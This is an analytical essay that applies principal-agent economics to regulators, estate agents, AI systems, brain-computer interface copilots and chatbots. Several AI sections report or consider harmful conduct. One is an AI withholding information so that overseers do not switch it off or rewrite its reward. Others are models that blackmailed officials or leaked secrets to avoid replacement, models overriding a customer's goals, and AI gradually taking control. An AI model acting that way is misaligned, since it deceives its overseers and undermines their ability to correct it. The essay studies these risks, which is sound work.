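A Frankish king could not easily dismiss a mayor who had put him on the throne, but most people who hire someone can end the arrangement. A homeowner can change estate agents, and shareholders can vote out a company's directors. They still often follow advice that they are in no position to check. Economists call the person who wants the work done the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*. (The word is narrower here than in "composite agent", which would cover the two of them together.)

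The *principal-agent problem* arises when an agent and the principal they work for want different things, and the agent knows something the principal can't easily find out. The agent may hide a fact before the deal, as when a dealer doesn't mention that a used car is faulty, which economists call adverse selection. Or the agent may hide what they do afterwards, as when an employee slacks off while nobody is watching, which is known as moral hazard.

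### What an agent earns by knowing more

An *agency rent* is the amount an agent gets beyond the pay that would have been enough if the principal could see everything. Suppose an employer earns $1,000 if a project succeeds. A worker who makes an effort succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and one who makes none still succeeds 40 per cent of the time by luck. The worker needs at least $60 to make the effort. If the employer could watch him, she would pay $60 and expect to keep $740.

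She can't watch him, so she offers a bonus for success. Effort costs him $60 and raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $150 to make the effort worthwhile. At $150, he will collect it 80 per cent of the time and can expect $120. Of that, $60 covers his effort and the other $60 is rent. The employer can expect to keep $680.

The worker in the example earns a rent because his effort is hidden and he has no money to pay for the job in advance. If he could pay $60 up front, the employer would charge him that and the rent would disappear.

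Hidden effort can also cause the principal a loss that benefits nobody. If success is worth only $200, effort adds $80 to the expected result and costs the worker $60, so both could benefit from it. But the employer would have to pay $120 on average to get it. She therefore offers no bonus and relies on luck, the worker earns no rent, and the $20 net gain from effort is lost.

### Formal and real authority

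The right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't know where each option would lead. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a model in which real authority passes to an agent while the principal keeps the formal right to decide.

The principal hires an agent to look for a project. There are at least three candidates, and at first they look identical to both parties. Each party would find at least one project bad enough that neither wants to pick blindly. Both can investigate, which takes time and effort. The principal learns what every project would bring with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. A party whose investigation fails learns nothing from it.

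If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. The model assumes that his favourite brings her some benefit on average, while turning it down would leave her with no project at all. If neither is informed, nothing happens. So the agent in effect decides with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

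Suppose the principal is informed 20 per cent of the time (*E* = 0.2) and the agent 90 per cent (*e* = 0.9). Although she has the final say in every case, she uses her own judgement in 20 per cent of them. He decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, and in the remaining 8 per cent they do nothing.

How much the principal loses depends on how often she and the agent have the same favourite. If they agree 70 per cent of the time, she gets her favourite in 20 + 0.7 × 72 = 70.4 per cent of cases and approves something she would not have chosen in 21.6 per cent. If they agree 95 per cent of the time, she approves something she would not have chosen in 3.6 per cent. Greater agreement makes the arrangement better for her but does not change who governs it, because when they disagree the agent still prevails 72 per cent of the time and she prevails 20 per cent.

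Her approval is rational, because with the same effort and no agent she would get her favourite only 20 per cent of the time. The agent's knowledge also gives her less reason to acquire her own. If a successful project is worth *B* to her, finding out for herself improves her expected result by (1 − *αe*)*B*, where *α* is the share of cases in which they agree. This gain is 0.37*B* when they agree 70 per cent of the time and about 0.15*B* when they agree 95 per cent of the time. As the agent becomes better informed or more trustworthy, she checks less, and his real authority grows although nobody has transferred any right to him.

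Aghion and Tirole also find that a principal has a reason not to check too much, because an agent who expects her to overrule him gains less from investigating and so investigates less. In their model, the best organisation always gives the principal more subordinates than she can supervise well, because being overloaded makes it believable that she will leave them alone. Urgency has a similar effect. They remark that outside examiners who first look at a thesis when it arrives usually have to accept it.

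Some principals can reverse an agent's decision after the fact, but only at a cost. Suppose that undoing a project costs the principal 5. She will accept a loss of 3 but reverse a decision that loses her 10, so an agent who knows this cost can impose a loss of up to 5 without being reversed. The higher the cost, the more room the agent has. Aghion and Tirole give impeachment of a president as an example of costly reversal.

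The model depends on the assumption that following the agent beats doing nothing. Suppose the agent's recommendation brings the principal a gain of 1 when they agree and a loss of *L* when they disagree. She should then accept it only if *α* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). If the loss is four times the gain, they have to agree more than 80 per cent of the time. An ignorant principal therefore keeps some control, because she will reject every recommendation from an agent who disagrees with her too often. She can also refuse to approve any project until the agent produces evidence that it is not one of the harmful ones, although this works only if she can verify the evidence.

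### Choosing what the principal sees

When the agent lacks formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, he decides which of the options he has investigated to report, and the principal then chooses from what she knows. This gives him a power that is easy to overlook because he never overrules her.

Suppose an agent has found three options. The first is worth 10 to the principal and 0 to the agent, the second 6 to her and 8 to him, and the third 2 to her and 10 to him. If she does nothing, she gets 4. He shows her only the second option, and she accepts it because 6 is better than 4. She has chosen freely and is better off than before, but she would have taken the first option if she had known about it.

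If doing nothing were worth only 1 to her, he would show her the third option alone, and she would accept that too. So the agent's power to steer her grows as her alternative gets worse, even if his knowledge and her formal rights stay the same. A Merovingian king who gave ambassadors the answers his mayor had suggested was in a similar position, as is, to a lesser degree, someone who sends a message that a chatbot drafted.

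A principal can protect herself by learning about options from someone other than her agent, even someone she doesn't completely trust. A rival agent with different interests would probably show her the first option, if only to win her business.

### Estate agents selling their own homes

This is hard to measure in the field, because an observer seldom knows what the agent would have done without a conflict of interest. Estate agents provide a rare comparison, since they sometimes sell their own homes. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared those sales with sales agents made for clients. After adjusting for observable features of the houses, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The difference was larger where the agent's information advantage was greater.

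Suppose a real estate agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the sale price, and a client's house could sell for $300,000 today or for 3.7 per cent more after another week and a half. Waiting would bring an extra $11,100, but the agent would get only about $167 of it and would have to keep showing the house. He therefore has reason to persuade the client that today's offer is a good one. When the house is his own, he gets nearly all of the $11,100.

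This is close to a swap test. An agent has the same training and knows the same market whether he is selling his own house or a client's, and only his stake in the price differs. The match is imperfect because agents may own better-kept houses or be more patient than other sellers, and the data may not capture these differences. A 2005 study of condominiums by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas found a similar premium of 3 to 7 per cent, though the same doubt applies.

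If the figures are right, the agent's extra knowledge gives him real but narrow influence. The client's house still sells, at a price within a few per cent of what the agent would have got if it were his own. The client can also limit the damage by looking up what nearby houses sold for or asking a second agent for a valuation.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator officially works for the public and knows far more about banks or airlines than most voters do. In *regulatory capture*, the regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory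 capture" in that paper, although it is now widely associated with him.

Stigler listed four things an industry wants from the state: money, protection from new competitors, measures against rival products, and help fixing prices. As an example of protection from new competitors, he noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

His explanation rests mostly on incentives and has little to do with industries being cleverer than voters. By his figures, quotas on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 for each person in the country at the time. He thought an informed public would have voted them down. But people can't vote on every such question, so they leave most of them to representatives with wide discretion. Few voters would spend a weekend studying oil policy to save $25, whereas a refiner's profits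 might depend on the quotas.

Stigler's evidence was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits on four-wheeled lorries were looser where more farmers owned lorries, where the roads were better, and where railway journeys were longer, because lorries took less business from trains there. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway.

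Later scholars have asked for better proof of capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the contributors accept that capture happens, but the editors, Carpenter and Moss, argue that observers diagnose it far too readily. They compare a typical claim of capture to a case in which a father is murdered days after a quarrel with his son. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on that alone. One often-cited piece of evidence for capture is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because it would grow friendlier to them with age. The letter is evidence of what Olney expected, but it doesn't show how the commission went on to behave.

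Carpenter and Moss therefore define capture more strictly. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they require regulation to move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A researcher must then show what the public interest was, that policy departed from it, and that the industry intentionally caused the departure. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the laws Congress passed can be used to measure the public interest, and that capture ranges from weak to strong. Few studies meet the whole standard. Much of the evidence consists of correlations between agencies' decisions and what some group wanted, and *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, describes how difficult it is to infer capture from them.

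One of Carpenter and Moss's examples also shows what the swap test can add. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi argued that an American rule on cotton dust was stable because it served the interests of large textile firms. Having paid to comply, they no longer asked for changes, presumably because the expense kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law, or public support could explain the rule's survival equally well. By Viscusi's own account, moreover, the firms had changed their minds about the rule. If it survived both while they wanted it changed and after they stopped, their wishes can't have been the only thing keeping it in place.

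### Does a cleverer agent do more harm?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how people might gradually lose control of their future to the AI systems working for them. The systems would pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as reported profits or few complaints to the police, and these measures would match what people wanted less and less. Some systems would also seek influence, and people would eventually be unable to correct them.

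The economist Robin Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this doesn't fit the large literature on agents. He accepts that more capable AI systems would probably earn larger rents, but he expects the rents and other losses from imperfect control to grow roughly in step with the value of the work. To adapt the earlier example, suppose the employer hires a more talented worker, who succeeds 90 per cent of the time with effort and 60 per cent without. The bonus has to rise to $200 and the rent doubles to $120, but the employer's expected profit also rises, from $680 to $720.

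As Hanson reads it, Christiano's argument requires the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up far worse off. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature to support that. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide more, when results are noisier, when few other agents could do the job, and when agents can coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents' rents in those models are usually modest.

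He also asks readers to picture a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom. He writes that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by picking abler people, and he suspects the child does better. The model of dictators and their viziers does describe one way the child could do worse. He thinks anyone who considers AI a special case has to show why.

The weak point of these models is that they usually assume the principal, like the agent, reasons perfectly, so the agent may know more than she does but can't be more intelligent. Because economists have rarely modeled a gap in intelligence, the lack of findings that it matters is poor evidence that it doesn't. People who searched for models with a less rational principal, and asked several contract theorists for help, found only two papers. Economists more often study the opposite situation, in which a firm writes contracts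 that exploit its customers' mistakes.

The results are also very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. In the first example, raising only the worker's chance of succeeding by luck, from 40 to 55 per cent, more than doubles the rent, from $60 to $132. At 60 per cent the employer is better off offering no bonus, and the rent disappears. So the modest rents in one model are little guide to the rents in a different job. The models usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one he takes. Many people who worry about AI fear an action that nobody had thought of. An economist can add such an action to a model, but the harm then follows directly from having added it.

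Hanson sees this sort of objection as a generic excuse for ignoring a literature, since critics could say that any theory leaves out some combination of assumptions. He has a point about brittleness, but less of one about intelligence, because the dispute is about how much a gap in intelligence matters.

Christiano has said that his scenario does not need unusually high rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones, save them and use them much later to shape the future. An agency rent measures what the agent takes while doing the job, not what he does with it afterwards. If an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, her loss is enormous but isn't an agency rent. AI systems' rents could even be smaller than people's, because a company can copy an AI system cheaply and the copies would compete for the work.

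Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, took up the example of the child ruler in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). His examples were Edward V of England, whose "protector" Richard III deposed him and probably had him killed, and Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, whose chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. In politics, agents have often been able to take everything. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if institutions or rivals can restrain AI systems too, and Armstrong doubts that people can count on that.

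Armstrong's examples have the same selection bias as most stories about wicked regents. A reader of his post commented that the useful comparison is between child and adult rulers. If advisers deposed both at the same rate, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser would seem to matter little. Nobody in the exchange had figures for those rates.

His point about institutions holds despite this objection, because it does not depend on how often regents rebel. Levitt and Syverson measured a loss of about 4 per cent in a market with courts, professional licences and plenty of other estate agents, so their figure does not show how much an agent would take if the client could neither sue nor leave. People might stop using AI systems that nobody could hold to their terms, but only if they noticed the problem in time and could still manage without the systems.

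### Contracts with gaps

The economists' models of rents mostly assume a contract that says what the agent will get for each result, but real contracts leave a great deal out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares them with the reward functions that designers use to train AI systems, which score each thing the system might do in each situation. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't foresee every situation, and some of what they care about is too hard to put into a score.

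An incomplete contract can do harm by rewarding only the measurable part of a job. If a school pays teachers only for test results, they have reason to neglect everything the tests miss. Economists have shown that it may be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task, even if that task is then done less well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest the same holds for AI systems, whose designers tend to concentrate on whatever improves the score.

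People cope with gaps in contracts partly because their shared culture and legal system fill them. A removal worker paid by the box knows without being told not to throw the boxes down the stairs, and a court would agree. An AI system that has only its reward function lacks this background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building systems that can supply the missing terms as a person would, but they do not claim to have built one.

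Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use Aghion and Tirole to raise a more troubling possibility, though they call it speculative. A human supervisor needs good reasons to switch an AI system off, and the system itself may be the best source of them. A system able to plan around its supervisor might withhold information she needs, or keep quiet about a flaw in its reward function so that nobody rewrites the function. If systems do behave this way, a designer may have to choose between a system that people can oversee and one that performs better.

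### AI systems as hired agents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the comparison has become literal. In many current products, one AI system splits a task into parts, hands them to others and combines the results. The supervisor, which may also be a person, can't see everything the workers see. Each worker has its own instructions and tools. Nobody can reliably read its reasoning from its internal workings, and its written explanations may not match how it reached its answer. The supervisor could in principle check every step, but if checking took longer than the task, delegating would be pointless.

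Hidden information does no harm if the workers share the supervisor's goals. Rauba and colleagues think AI agents sometimes do not, citing experiments in which models from several companies blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach their goals. They sort such behaviour into the economists' two categories. A system that secretly acts against its principal now is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well until people trust it with more power is a case of adverse selection, because it has misrepresented what kind of agent it is.

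The experiments they cite were simulations, and some left the model no honest way to reach its goal. They are evidence that a conflict can arise, but poor evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

The economists' remedies may be harder to apply to AI agents than their vocabulary. An employer can offer a bonus because she knows that workers want money. Rauba and colleagues propose limiting what AI agents can do and designing rewards that favour honest work, but the rewards would require knowing what the agent wants, which is hidden from the people it works for. They answer critics who doubt that language models act rationally by saying that developers train the models to optimise an objective. But that describes the training, and a trained system can have habits that don't serve any single objective.

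In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task on behalf of a customer, and both overrode the customer's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour in a more nuanced way when the researchers changed who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to what it had learned in training. Both models are long out of date, and one shopping task is a narrow test. But whatever the models brought to the task from their training came from OpenAI, which was not a party to the sale.

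## Brain-computer interfaces with an AI assistant

Merge Labs plans in terms of decades, so the closest working example of a person joined to an AI is a brain-computer interface whose software helps finish what the user starts. Researchers have built such systems for computer cursors, wheelchairs and robotic arms. Engineers call the arrangement *shared control* when it combines the person's and the machine's commands into one action. The machine usually steers better than the person can, because the person's commands arrive through a noisy signal.

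### Turning brain activity into commands

A person who tries to move a paralysed leg still produces electrical activity in the parts of the brain that control movement. A *decoder* is software that learns how this activity differs from one attempted movement to another. To train the decoder, the user attempts movements on request while electrodes record the activity. The decoder then converts new activity into a command, such as a direction and speed for a cursor.

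Electrodes inside the brain give the clearest signal. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Over nearly two years he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at about 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He labelled all but roughly 14,600 of the sentences, or 92 per cent, as at least mostly correct. His labels are good evidence of how well the device served him, because he could compare each sentence with what he had meant to say.

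Electroencephalography (EEG) records through the scalp and needs no surgery, but the signal is much weaker than from implanted electrodes, so designers of EEG systems have the most reason to let a machine compensate. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (2022) describes several levels of help, from sensors that only inform the user about the surroundings to a wheelchair or robotic arm that works semi-autonomously.

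To help beyond the lowest level, the software needs an estimate of what the user wants. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) notes that some users of brain interfaces would find it very hard or impossible to state their goal explicitly. For these users, the software has to infer the goal from the same noisy brain signal that made help necessary.

### The blending rule

Many systems combine the two commands with a weighted average:

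action = (1 − *a*) · user command + *a* · machine command

The commands are usually velocities. At *a* = 0 the user has full control, and at *a* = 1 the machine does. To produce the machine's command, the software first estimates the user's goal and then plans a path to it. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested with users how *a* should be chosen. They concluded that it should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and also on the particular user. Roboticists still use the rule, usually increasing *a* as the software becomes more confident about the goal.

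A simple measure of confidence is

*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*),

where *d* is the distance from the robot's hand to the object that the software has picked as the goal, and *D* is the distance at which confidence falls to zero.

Suppose a mug and a glass of water stand 40 cm apart, and the robot's hand is between them, 10 cm from the mug. The user wants the glass. The software picks the nearer object, the mug, uses *D* = 40 cm and sets *a* equal to its confidence, which is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. The user commands full speed towards the glass (+1) and the machine commands full speed towards the mug (−1). The combined command is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5, so the hand moves towards the mug at half speed, against the user's command.

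The mistake then reinforces itself. When the hand is 4 cm from the mug, the software's confidence has risen to 0.9 and the hand is moving towards the mug at 0.8 of full speed. The software has received no new information about the user, because its own command produced the movement that raised its confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa listed this loop between prediction and behaviour among the problems a robot might face.

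Better software would treat the user's resistance as evidence against its estimate. Designers can also cap *a*. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps it at 0.8 so that the person always has some control. But when the two commands point in opposite directions, the user's direction wins only if the user's command is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as strong as the machine's, or more than four times as strong at *a* = 0.8. For the user's direction to win whenever opposing commands are equally strong, the cap would have to be below 0.5.

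A weak signal makes this worse. If the decoder passes on only a quarter of the user's intended strength, the machine overrides the user whenever *a* is above 0.2. People who need the most help are therefore the least able to overrule the machine.

Designers have not settled how much help the AI should give. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) calls a system timid if it helps only when very confident, and reports that users often lose control when the robot's confidence is high and that the confidence estimates are noisy. Some systems avoid the estimate by replacing the user's command only when that command would lead to an unsafe state.

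*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which users preferred to have more control, even though highly autonomous systems outperformed direct control from the brain. In Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, people with and without spinal cord injuries could tell the researchers how to change the function that set *a*. This lets users correct how much control the machine has, which matters more than having a large share of control over any one movement.

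The *a* in this rule weights commands, unlike the *w* in the weighted sum of goals. The software in the example is not pursuing the mug as a goal of its own. It was built to bring the user whatever the user wants, and its estimate of what that is is wrong. The user would also end up with the mug if the software did have that goal, but here correcting the estimate would remove the whole disagreement, which would not work with a cheating estate agent.

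### The UCLA copilots

Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested AI assistance with EEG in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that three participants had no motor impairment and one was paralysed from the waist down. All four wore electrode caps. One AI "copilot" helped them move a cursor, and another helped them move a robotic arm.

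The decoder had to respond to attempted movement, but eye movements can contaminate EEG. In one training task, the researchers therefore put a written instruction such as "Left Leg" at any of eight places on the screen, regardless of the movement it asked for, so a decoder that relied on where the participant was looking would do badly. They also checked whether the decoder's internal signals revealed the instruction's position and found no consistent sign that they did.

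In the cursor task, eight targets lay in a circle around the centre of the screen. The participant had to move the cursor to the indicated target within 24 seconds and hold it there for half a second. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, the copilot raised the hit rate 3.9 times for the paralysed participant and 2.1 times on average for the others.

In the main test of the arm, participants had to move four blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not do the task without it. The review gives his success rate as 93 per cent. This would fit 26 of 28 blocks, but it can't be the share of attempts that succeeded, because he made only seven.

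In a simpler task, participants had to put one block on one cross. The trial ended as soon as they put a block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 trials without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three together succeeded in 25 of 80 trials without it and 63 with it.

His results on the two arm tasks differ widely, and one likely reason is that only the longer task let him correct a mistake, by moving a block from the wrong cross to the right one. The time limits also differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, a copilot that was often unhelpful on a single attempt became useful when he could try again.

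The study also had only one patient and no control group, and its tasks did not imitate daily life, as the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). Two more people with paraplegia tried the system for one day, but the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well enough, and the researchers did not look for other movements that might have worked. The 3.9 figure therefore comes from one man whose brain signals suited the decoder.

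### Who defined the goals

The arm's copilot used a camera image of the table. The researchers cropped the image to the arm's working area and had an object-recognition program search it for "small cube" and "cross". Every match was a possible goal. The copilot also received the arm's position, which reflected the user's commands so far. The hand began to descend automatically about 22 cm from the nearest goal, and it picked up or put down a block automatically whenever it came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available goal.

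This is a simple inference that treats being near an object as wanting it. It was reasonable for this table because neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, so a user could steer between them without entering either one's zone. On a crowded kitchen table, a system following the same rule would grab things that the user was only passing.

The researchers tried a rule that took more account of the paralysed participant's movements on four of his seven long sequences. The hand had to be close to the goal, and the goal also had to score highest on a formula that included the hand's direction of movement. Twice this rule stopped the arm from putting a block on a cross it had already reached, and once the arm picked up a different block instead of the one he needed next. Each error delayed him by about 5 to 18 seconds, and Lee and colleagues left them in his results. The errors apparently occurred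 because his movements came through the same noisy signal.

The cursor's copilot was a neural network that learned by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. Fernández says the approach uses previous movements and context to infer the user's goal. The designers supplied much of that context by placing the targets, which were the only places on the screen worth reaching.

They also told the participants which target to hit and which block to move, so the study is poor evidence about what people would do with such an arm if they could choose freely. It suits the swap test, though, because the researchers changed the person's goal from trial to trial and kept the copilot the same. A copilot that ignored the user and picked one of four blocks and one of four crosses at random would succeed about once in 16 trials, or twice in 32. The paralysed participant succeeded ten times, well above that,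 so his goal did direct the arm, although unreliably.

If the researchers had changed the description "small cube" to "red cup", the copilot would have stopped helping the participant with the blocks, however much he wanted to move them. It also would not have helped someone leave a block in the gap between two crosses, because its rule covers only pick-ups and releases near a listed goal. The person chooses among the listed goals, but the designers decide what is on the list. An agent who decides which options to report has similar power over a principal, though the UCLA designers had no reason to hide anything from their participants.

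In these systems the copilot steers better than the user but does not choose the goal, which counts against the second premise. The evidence is not strong, because the designers gave the copilots only the goals on their list, and a copilot that does not know what a block is for cannot form its own goal for where the block should go. The copilots are also no better than their users at planning or understanding people, the abilities that worry critics of merging.

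The blending rule can also work without a list of goals. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses it to teach a robot while the robot works. When the robot goes wrong, a person steps in, the software blends the person's command with the robot's own, and the robot learns from the blended action. Suppose *a* is 0.5, the person moves the hand 4 cm to the left and the robot's command is 2 cm to the right. The robot moves 1 cm to the left and learns from that. An older method gives the person full control during a correction, so the robot would learn from the whole 4 cm. Blending may make the robot's movements smoother, but it also lets the command being corrected weaken the correction.

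### What users say about who is acting

People who use brain-computer interfaces often come to feel that the machine's movements are their own. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper, draws on interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine users. One, Nicole, said the robotic arm became hers on about the second day of training, and that she stopped saying "Look what the arm did" and started saying "Look at what I did." Another was annoyed with himself after a wrong command because he thought he had not concentrated.

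That reaction complicates the conflict test. The decoder may have produced the wrong command, and a user who mistakes the machine's errors for their own will report few disagreements with it, even if there were many.

In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), by contrast, seven people controlled a computer through an EEG headset, and all felt only partial or low control. One said that an algorithm or artificial intelligence had controlled the keys. For three participants, the sense of control depended on the feedback they got. Such reports may reflect how smoothly a device works more than whose goals it follows.

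Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six Australians among the fifteen people who received an implant designed to warn of likely epileptic seizures, not to produce movement. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held device gave the warning. The patient could then take medication or get to a safe place.

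Four of the six felt more in control or more confident, and one of them, Patient 6, described a new identity. She said the device seemed "like an alien at first", but later "it was me, it became me". She could bake and shower safely, and felt nothing could stop her. Patient 3 had spent years pretending her epilepsy did not exist. She found the device "always beeping and always red". It made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do, and left her depressed. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and "just kept on doing my own thing".

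The device gave all three patients the same kind of advice, and each could disregard it, so their different feelings about control cannot come from the division of authority between person and machine. Only Patient 4 seems to have disregarded the advice regularly. Gilbert and colleagues warn that the patients' accounts cannot show how accurate their perceptions were, and they class Patient 6's sense that she could do anything as a distorted view of her abilities. *Narrative Devices* objects that their analysis takes too narrow a view of how information can affect a person's identity. Six patients are too few to show how common either reaction is.

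### When the device changes what the person wants

*Deep brain stimulation* sends electrical pulses into the brain through implanted electrodes. Doctors use it to treat Parkinson's disease and some severe psychiatric conditions. Because it acts on the brain directly, it can alter the goals that the tests are supposed to compare.

Most patients in the interview studies do not describe the device as an intruder. *Becoming more oneself?* reports that no one in a group treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder felt alienated by the device, and one compared it to a new hip that its owner forgets about. In an earlier study of 29 people with Parkinson's, three had trouble accepting the device in their bodies. One of them accepted it after she made an artwork out of her chest X-ray. The participants in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* tended to feel more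 like the people they had been before the illness. One called himself a cyborg, without distress, and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

Other patients have said they felt like a machine or had lost their true self. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a 2025 review of research on removing implants, found reports of powerlessness and lost control, and also of a new sense of liberty. One reason for removal was that the patient wanted the device out. Few publications on the subject are interview studies. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covered 77 publications, of which 10 were interview studies and 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion.

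A device that reads the brain can leave the user a clear way to stop it. MIT's *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain implants, describes a Stanford decoder for inner speech that starts only when the user silently thinks a passphrase. A stimulator that adjusts itself to the patient's brain activity is harder to check. The essay raises the question of who controls the resulting behaviour and mentions the worry that such systems could nudge people towards goals the designers chose. Designers do choose a target, such as less tremor, which the patient would usually share. There would be more room to disagree about the target of a device that adjusted mood, but the device would also affect the patient's willingness to disagree.

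*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's whose stimulation brought on a lasting manic state that drugs could not control. While the device was on, his doctors considered him unable to give informed consent. The philosopher Kraemer suggested that he might have chosen to keep the device on because he felt authentic in that state and found life without stimulation alienating. The paper calls this speculative because it rests on her reading of the case, not on anything he said.

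Asking him what he wanted would not have settled the matter, because with the device on, his answer would come partly from the stimulation, much as a fed mouse under the light gives the response for fasting. Switching the device off would show what he wanted without it, but he would then be answering with his Parkinson's symptoms back.

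## Chatbots and their users

A chatbot reaches its user only through words, and the user can ignore it or close the window. That is a much weaker connection than an electrode in the brain. But many people ask chatbots about matters that robotic arms don't deal with, such as whether to leave a partner. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

### A week of conversations with Claude

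Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to measure how often a chatbot leaves its user with less power. By their definition, people lose power in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values.

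Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the land is only scrub, or pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife. Or they might know what they think but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the chatbot that doesn't match their views.

The definition excludes the loss of skills that people no longer need, such as steering by the stars. It also excludes deference in itself, because a patient who trusts a good doctor may get exactly what they want. The study's question is thus close to the question of who governs, since it leaves out how much of the work the machine does.

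A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured each conversation's *potential* to do these kinds of harm. A small Claude model first removed conversations to which these harms hardly apply, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. A conversation is severe on the scale for beliefs if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information, on the scale for value judgements if the user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude, and on the scale for actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

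The table combines rates from the paper with rates from Anthropic's summary of it. The last column counts conversations in which users seemed to have acted on the result, for example because they told Claude they had sent a message.

| Risk to the user | Mild | Moderate | Severe | User seemed to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
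| Value judgements handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions handed over | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate on one of the scales, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which make up roughly two-fifths of all use. Ratings were worse when users seemed vulnerable or emotionally attached to Claude.

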